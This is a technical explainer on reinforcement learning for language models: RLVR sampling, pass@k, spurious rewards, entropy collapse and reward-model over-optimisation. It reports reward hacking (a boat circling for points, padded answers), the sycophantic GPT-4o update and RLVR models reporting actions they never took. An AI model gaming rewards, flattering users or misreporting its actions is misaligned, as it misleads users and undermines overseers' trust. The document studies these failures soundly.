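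### Groups that teach nothing

Coverage determines how often a training group contains anything to learn from. With 16 responses to a prompt and a success rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. GRPO also needs at least one failure, because it compares each reward with the group's average.

| Success rate | At least one success | At least one success and one failure |
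|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | Over 99.9% | 97.2% |
| 0.99 | Over 99.9% | 14.9% |

If all 16 responses in a group fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty. At a success rate of 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains a success. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a lone correct response an advantage of about 3.9, so the model learns a lot from it, but the developer has to sample about 1,000 responses on average to get one.

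Developers therefore select prompts by difficulty. According to Lambert, many teams sample several responses per prompt before training and keep the prompts that the model solves about 20–80% of the time. Others filter during training, since a hard prompt may become easy as the model improves. Some save the hardest problems for later in training.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses dynamic sampling. The system keeps generating responses, discarding groups in which every response passes or every response fails, until the batch is full of mixed groups. When the researchers added this method, the last of five successive changes, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. The DAPO team argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a few very long responses usually account for most of the generation time. Its own training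 reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. Yue and colleagues later found that the method takes about three to six times as many samples per batch.

Filtering makes better use of computation, but it discards the problems that would require the model to find something new. A model trained only on problems it already solves fairly often can become more reliable without learning to solve harder ones.

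### Does RLVR find new solutions?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, they generate $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. With two correct answers among eight, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$.

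A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem 25% of the time and another 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 13.5% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, because the model now usually fails the second problem even with 256 attempts.

The researchers compared base and RLVR-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on six mathematics benchmarks, and also ran tests on code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

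In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
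| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the held-out problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points. Most of that loss came after step 150. At that step, pass@256 was 0.8 points below the base model on the held-out problems and 1 point above it on MATH-500. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were 0.1 points above the base model on the held-out problems at about the same stage. The evidence that RLVR adds little at pass@256 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always narrows what a model can solve.

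On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had not solved.

With many attempts, a model can also reach correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one valid solution for five of six problems with the base model and for four of six with the trained model. Coding tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the manually checked samples are small.

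The conclusion that the base model bounds the trained one also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible response some probability, and with enough attempts even sampling tokens at random would solve every problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, we can call that amplification or discovery, but only the trained model is useful to someone with a single attempt.

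### Longer training and overtraining

In an early reply, NVIDIA's ProRL argued that previous experiments covered a narrow range of tasks and stopped before real exploration could begin, according to Pan and colleagues' summary. It also argued that longer training on unfamiliar tasks can produce new solutions.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another NVIDIA report on prolonged training, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and precise instructions. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues also found large gains in pass@1, so such gains alone can't settle the dispute. The model also started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it already had some of that much stronger model's reasoning patterns.

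A more direct reply comes from Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@256 falls but deny that this shows a lack of new abilities. The effect of a small improvement in $p$ on pass@k is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k = 256$, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate is about 198 at a success rate of 0.001 and practically zero at 1/8. If one of eight training responses is correct and the true rate is near 1/8, more training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, which is already almost 1. By this measure, most of standard RLVR is overtraining. The extra training can also concentrate probability on a few solutions, which can affect other problems.

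They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Repeated passes over the same problems may also explain the late losses in the table above, since 450 steps amounted to about 29 passes through the 2,000 problems.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number changed from solvable to unsolvable. Luck may explain some of the newly solvable problems. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so it could solve the problem in a second set of 256 attempts without any training.

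An intervention by Yuan and colleagues is better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where none of eight responses was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the higher the success rate, the more it fell. GRPO gets no gradient from groups in which every response fails, so training on such problems needs a rule that still penalises the wrong responses. Building on this idea, they developed a method that estimates how much each problem can still add to the set of solvable problems and concentrates training on those that can add the most. It improved average pass@k for a wide range of $k$.

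Other results from 2026 mostly support a conditional answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside help with exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the starting model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a suitable order of training problems can take a model beyond its base. Pan and colleagues conclude that RL mainly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

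### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities a model already has, even a bad reward might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
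|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 responses from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But models from other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. The correct reward also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

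Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 61% of the time, far more often than those without code. RL with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

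Random rewards favour no response, so their consistent effect is surprising. The researchers attribute it to clipping. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops influencing the update. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping shifts the result towards tokens that already have a high probability. Without clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. In the revised 2026 version, the researchers say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

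Critics question how large the gains were. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with a good prompt, which requires no training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, cites a baseline of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final accuracies stay the same, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. The corrected baseline is almost the same as the accuracy with the Python prompt, so a prompt may achieve most of the effect of random rewards without RL.

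The model may also have seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested correct, random and deliberately inverted rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains from spurious rewards to memorised shortcuts and identifies the layers that seem to activate them.

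Neither explanation is complete. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are, and says its training data probably doesn't overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* describes another view, that clipping is too weak to act as a signal and that spurious rewards also help strong models from other families. It leaves the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

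*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared correct and random rewards at different stages of pretraining. At the earliest checkpoint, after about 5 billion tokens, neither had any effect. From about 462 billion tokens onwards, correct rewards improved every run and beat random ones by an average of 29 to 98.5 points, depending on the checkpoint. Random rewards lowered accuracy in 59 runs, raised it in 28 and left it unchanged in one. There were only two runs with correct rewards per checkpoint, but the pattern fits the idea of coverage, which is that a reward can improve a model only once the model has some chance of earning it.

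### Entropy collapse

The variety that helps a model at the start can disappear during training. Researchers usually measure it by the entropy of the next-token choice, the same quantity used earlier to measure the information in a pass or fail mark. RLVR makes successful responses more likely, so the model samples them more often and is rewarded for them again, which makes the alternatives rarer. In the worst case, called entropy collapse, all responses in a group are nearly identical, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

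Collapse can leave more than one solution. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that models' reasoning on training problems converged on a small number of recurring structures.

DAPO's remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. It leaves the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let rare tokens vanish faster. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before clipping stops it. The difference compounds, so a useful token that rises by the maximum in every round reaches a probability of 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22.

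*DAPO* reports each change's contribution to Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Change, in the order added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

The higher limit kept entropy up but added only 2 points, and each technique's contribution might differ if they were added in another order. In tests by Yue and colleagues, DAPO's pass@256 on held-out Omni-MATH problems was 67.0%, the lowest of six algorithms and below the base model's 69.1%.

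The simplest way to get more varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* found that this only delays the collapse. It reports more success with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$), an upper clipping limit of 40%, and occasional resets of the reference policy to the current policy. Without the resets, the penalty grows until it stops further learning. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a KL coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Their coefficient was ten times as large and their reference policy was fixed, which may account for the difference.

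More entropy doesn't necessarily restore lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, and most alternatives to a good solution are wrong. Generating 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped a little, but the base model still did better at large $k$.

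### When sampling almost never succeeds

If a problem, like the combination lock, requires 20 separate correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. Developers would need about 60,000 groups of 16 responses to expect one success, and none of the methods for preserving entropy would reduce that number much.

Distillation can make such problems reachable because it trains the model to produce solutions like those of another model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and the distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k at every k they tested. This requires a teacher that can already solve the problems. Developers at the frontier have no such teacher, so they need easier intermediate problems, restarts from promising partial solutions, or feedback from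 an environment in which the model can test its ideas.

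## Why does over-optimisation dominate when the reward is learned from preferences?

A pretrained model can already write many different answers to a prompt, so it soon earns its first rewards. The same ability helps it find answers that the reward model overrates. Training then makes those answers more common.

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score (the proxy reward), and the goal is an answer that people find useful. The score and the usefulness of the answers usually both improve at first, but with further training the score keeps rising while usefulness stalls or falls.

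Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from the similar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised model earns high scores from the reward model even on prompts it has never seen, so checking those scores on held-out prompts would not reveal the problem. Detecting it takes a different measure, such as new human judgements. The two problems can occur together, because a reward model that has overfitted to its comparisons has more errors for the policy to exploit.

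### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, often written by the fine-tuned model before RL begins. It can then score any text, including text unlike anything in those pairs. Suppose the pairs for the opportunity-cost prompt contain answers of 20 to 150 words, and labellers usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer is better and give its highest scores to 1,000-word answers, even though labellers saw no answers of that length.

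The policy makes this worse as it learns, because each update moves its responses further from the ones the reward model learned from (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). Even random errors in the reward model cause problems. If a developer samples 100 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer scored highest only because the reward model overrated it.

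The KL penalty limits this search, and we can work out exactly how much. The KL-regularised objective from the first section has a best policy, which takes the reference policy's probabilities and reweights them by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is best, we can solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which gives

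$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

The reward is in the exponent, so a scoring error of $\varepsilon$ multiplies a response's odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's explanations is confident padding, and the reward model scores padding 1 point above everything else, although readers dislike it. The optimal policy then writes padding 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

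Researchers sometimes use a much smaller $\beta$. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.0001, so an error of 0.001 points multiplies the odds by about 22,000. In practice, training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, so the number of steps matters as well as $\beta$.

### Measuring the decline with a simulated labeller

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers would have to ask people to judge responses from every stage of training. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model compared pairs of responses and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and held back another 10,000 for testing.

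They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its gold score. They used two methods, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's weights alone, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy follows from $n$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives a divergence of 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

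In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ how much the reward model's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted those up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

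With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the slope of the RL curve, $a - b - b \log d$, is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1 = 1.5$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gold score peaks at a distance of 4.5 and falls back to its pre-RL level at 12.2. At greater distances, the policy scores lower than it did before RL.

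Larger proxy reward models postponed the decline. In RL, $a$ was about the same for every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example would move the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raise its height from 1.79 to 3.09. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches responses outside the reward model's training data and the link between proxy and gold scores breaks down. Answer length is one of their examples, as they had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better. They also describe regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise in the proxy score and cannot explain a decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent,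 normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy would be a real gain in the gold score, and that part would be half if the gold score and the noise had equal variances.

RL diverged much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so an equal number of nats does not mean the two methods optimised equally. At equal proxy scores, their results looked more alike, and RL reached a higher peak. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, RL typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

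### What a simulated labeller leaves out

Since the gold model defines what counts as good, the experiment cannot detect cases where the gold model's scores don't match what people want. Real labellers can also choose answers that only appear to meet their needs. The gold model's comparisons contained no random disagreement, unlike those of InstructGPT's labellers. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues add that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

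Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used human preferences instead. They split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored its responses with both. According to Lambert, improvements on the first reward model stopped transferring to the second at about 150,000 training samples. By then, the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. However, if both halves of the data contain the same bias, both reward models will probably learn it, and this test will not reveal it.

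An error of this kind occurred in ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update on April 28 because the model agreed with almost anything. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert's *Lecture 9* summarises OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward model trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward overpowered the main ones during RL. Lambert guesses that RL improves whichever objective is easiest to improve.

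Offline tests of the update looked good, and users who tried it in a comparison preferred it. Some expert testers said that it felt off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Users did prefer the update, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly might have encouraged sycophancy, because the error was in treating momentary approval as the goal.

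Some unpopular chatbot habits have causes other than over-optimisation. In 2023, Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and many people blamed too much RLHF. Lambert blames the data guidelines and the cautious balance that developers had chosen. If the labels reward such refusals, a policy that refuses is doing what its developers asked for. Clearer signs of over-optimisation include padding, constant apologies and endless repetition of one word, such as "JavaScript".

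### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, a developer chooses among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and may move at most $K$ nats from the starting policy. The gain in true reward is then at most

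$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this ceiling, and only more comparisons can. They help slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by roughly 40% if $p$ is 1.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, which gives little reason to prefer either. Both fitted much better than a gain proportional to $M$ (57.1%). The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy,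 so we don't yet know whether the formula holds for RL, or for human labels.

A more accurate reward model is not necessarily better to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied story writing with language models as judges. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that gave a verdict immediately and others that reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

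For example, in one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of the fixed pairs, up from 60.0% before its training. The policy trained with it reached a gold rating of 803 (an Elo rating, computed from pairwise wins as in chess), then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the original, less accurate judge had a rating of 542. Judges from partway through training also sometimes worked better than the final, more accurate ones.

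The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. The result still fits the mechanism above, because the policy keeps producing new stories that a fixed test set of human-written ones doesn't cover.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and all three over-optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that performance can start to decline before the first pass through the preference data ends. It concludes that over-optimisation occurs in preference learning generally, not only in the usual RLHF procedure.

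It is less clear whether larger policies over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result that, with DPO-type methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. But it also cites work on other tasks in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. A larger model may start with better answers but also be better at finding the reward model's errors, so greater size could either reduce or increase over-optimisation.

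### Is the one-step form to blame?

RLHF suffers from over-optimisation and usually treats a response as a single action. We can test whether the two are connected by looking at classical agents, whose actions change the state.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race. *OpenAI's o3*, a post in Lambert's Interconnects newsletter, recalls this case and one from his own research. He and his colleagues rewarded a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for forward speed, and it learned to move forward by turning cartwheels.

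Both agents acted over many steps, with real state transitions and a hand-written reward. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without the bandit form or a learned reward. It requires a reward that differs from the goal and an optimiser strong enough to exploit the difference.

The one-step advertising example from the first section also shows that over-optimisation depends on whether the reward matches the goal, not on the form of the problem. If the reward is clicks and the company wants clicks, more optimisation only helps. But if the company wants satisfied customers, a misleading advertisement can earn the most reward.

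The form may still affect how soon over-optimisation appears. A classical agent can't learn to circle in the lagoon if it never reaches it, but an RLHF policy gets a score for every answer from the start, so it can begin to exploit the reward model almost at once. The reward model also only approximates the goal on every prompt, whereas the score in an Atari game is often the goal itself.

Lambert distinguishes three eras of over-optimisation. In the control era, agents exploited brittle simulators and unrealistic tasks. In the RLHF era, models trained for too long on poor reward functions repeated random tokens. With RLVR, he says, models become very effective but behave more strangely, for example by reporting actions they never took. This account is consistent with the CoastRunners test, since the first era had no preference labels.

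In *Over Optimization*, Lambert goes further and calls over-optimisation a problem that "RLHF can never fully solve". His reason is that RLHF's reward is a learned model, while traditional reward functions are meant to capture the task completely. The boat's designers presumably meant their reward to do that too, so the difference is one of degree. His claim about RLHF has some support from theory. Both *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and Aouad and colleagues cite work by Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" pairs of rewards, in which improving one never makes the other worse. If all policies are possible, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

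However, this theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it before the developer stops. Even if a learned reward will always have exploitable errors, we can still expect a better reward model to allow much more useful training.

### Do KL penalties work?

The most common defence is the KL penalty, but findings on its effect conflict. Gao and colleagues trained with different penalties and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps.

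Stopping early helps on its own, and DeepSeek used reward models only briefly for R1 for the same reason. A developer can also set a fixed limit on the divergence. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests this limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that both a penalty and a limit can fail if the reward model makes occasional enormous errors. It treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

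Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy could raise this probability to $1/t$ and otherwise behave as before. That adds at least about 1 point to the average reward, because the extra responses earn at least $t$ each. The divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{2 \log t}{t},$$

or about 0.014 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The penalty practically disappears while the gain remains. By using slightly more of these responses, the policy can earn any average reward it likes at almost no cost. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so true quality need not improve at all.

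This does not work when the tail is light. If the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same change adds close to 1 nat of KL divergence however large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. Its results on random tokens were less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

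This is reassuring about catastrophic failure, but it does not explain ordinary over-optimisation, since under the theorem light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. Responses that the reward model overrates may tend to be worse, as is the case with very long answers. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tail problem, but not smaller errors that the policy can repeat in every response. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal when large values matter, as large profits and losses do for a trading agent.

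### Better reward models and fresh comparisons

Larger reward models and more data reduce over-optimisation, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up is not always feasible. It proposes training several reward models and combining their scores. Suppose three models give a padded answer 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 1.3, raised by one model's error, while the minimum is 0.4. The minimum is more cautious, but it may penalise a good answer that a single model underrates.

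Ensembles work best when the models make different errors. If all three learned from labellers who like long answers, all three may overrate the padding. Wolf and colleagues describe the gains from simple averaging in earlier work as limited. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Running several models also takes more computation, which researchers can avoid by averaging the models' weights into a single model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this kind of merging among current defences, along with estimates of the reward model's uncertainty and targeted retraining.

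Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly. In iterated RLHF, the developer trains the policy for a while, has labellers compare its latest responses, retrains the reward model and continues. The 1,000-word answers then appear in the training data, and labellers can reject them. Gao and colleagues extended their RL formula to $k$ equal rounds, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up:

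$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

With the earlier values, a single run to a distance of 12.2 ends with no improvement in the gold score. Four rounds of about 3 each would raise it to 6.8, and each further round of the same length would add as much as the first.

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the benefits faded sooner. They ran four rounds, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 and 160 million, and the gold model that labelled the preferences had 7 billion. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These models are tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

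Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round was the most robust choice, although it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

New comparisons also correct only the errors that labellers notice. If OpenAI had asked the users who preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o to compare its latest answers, they would probably have chosen the ones that agreed with them again, and a reward model trained on the new comparisons would still have rewarded agreement.

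## Does a verifiable reward prevent over-optimisation?

A program that checks whether an answer equals 77 gives no credit for length, confidence or agreement with the user, all of which reward models tend to overrate. The reward also has an upper limit, which rules out rare, enormous errors. We would therefore expect less over-optimisation in RLVR than in RLHF.

DeepSeek's experience supports this. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, and its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when training used the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. But the helpfulness model never scored competition code, so performance may have fallen partly because training neglected that skill. AIME scores also come from the same kind of answer check as the training reward, so they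 can't detect bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

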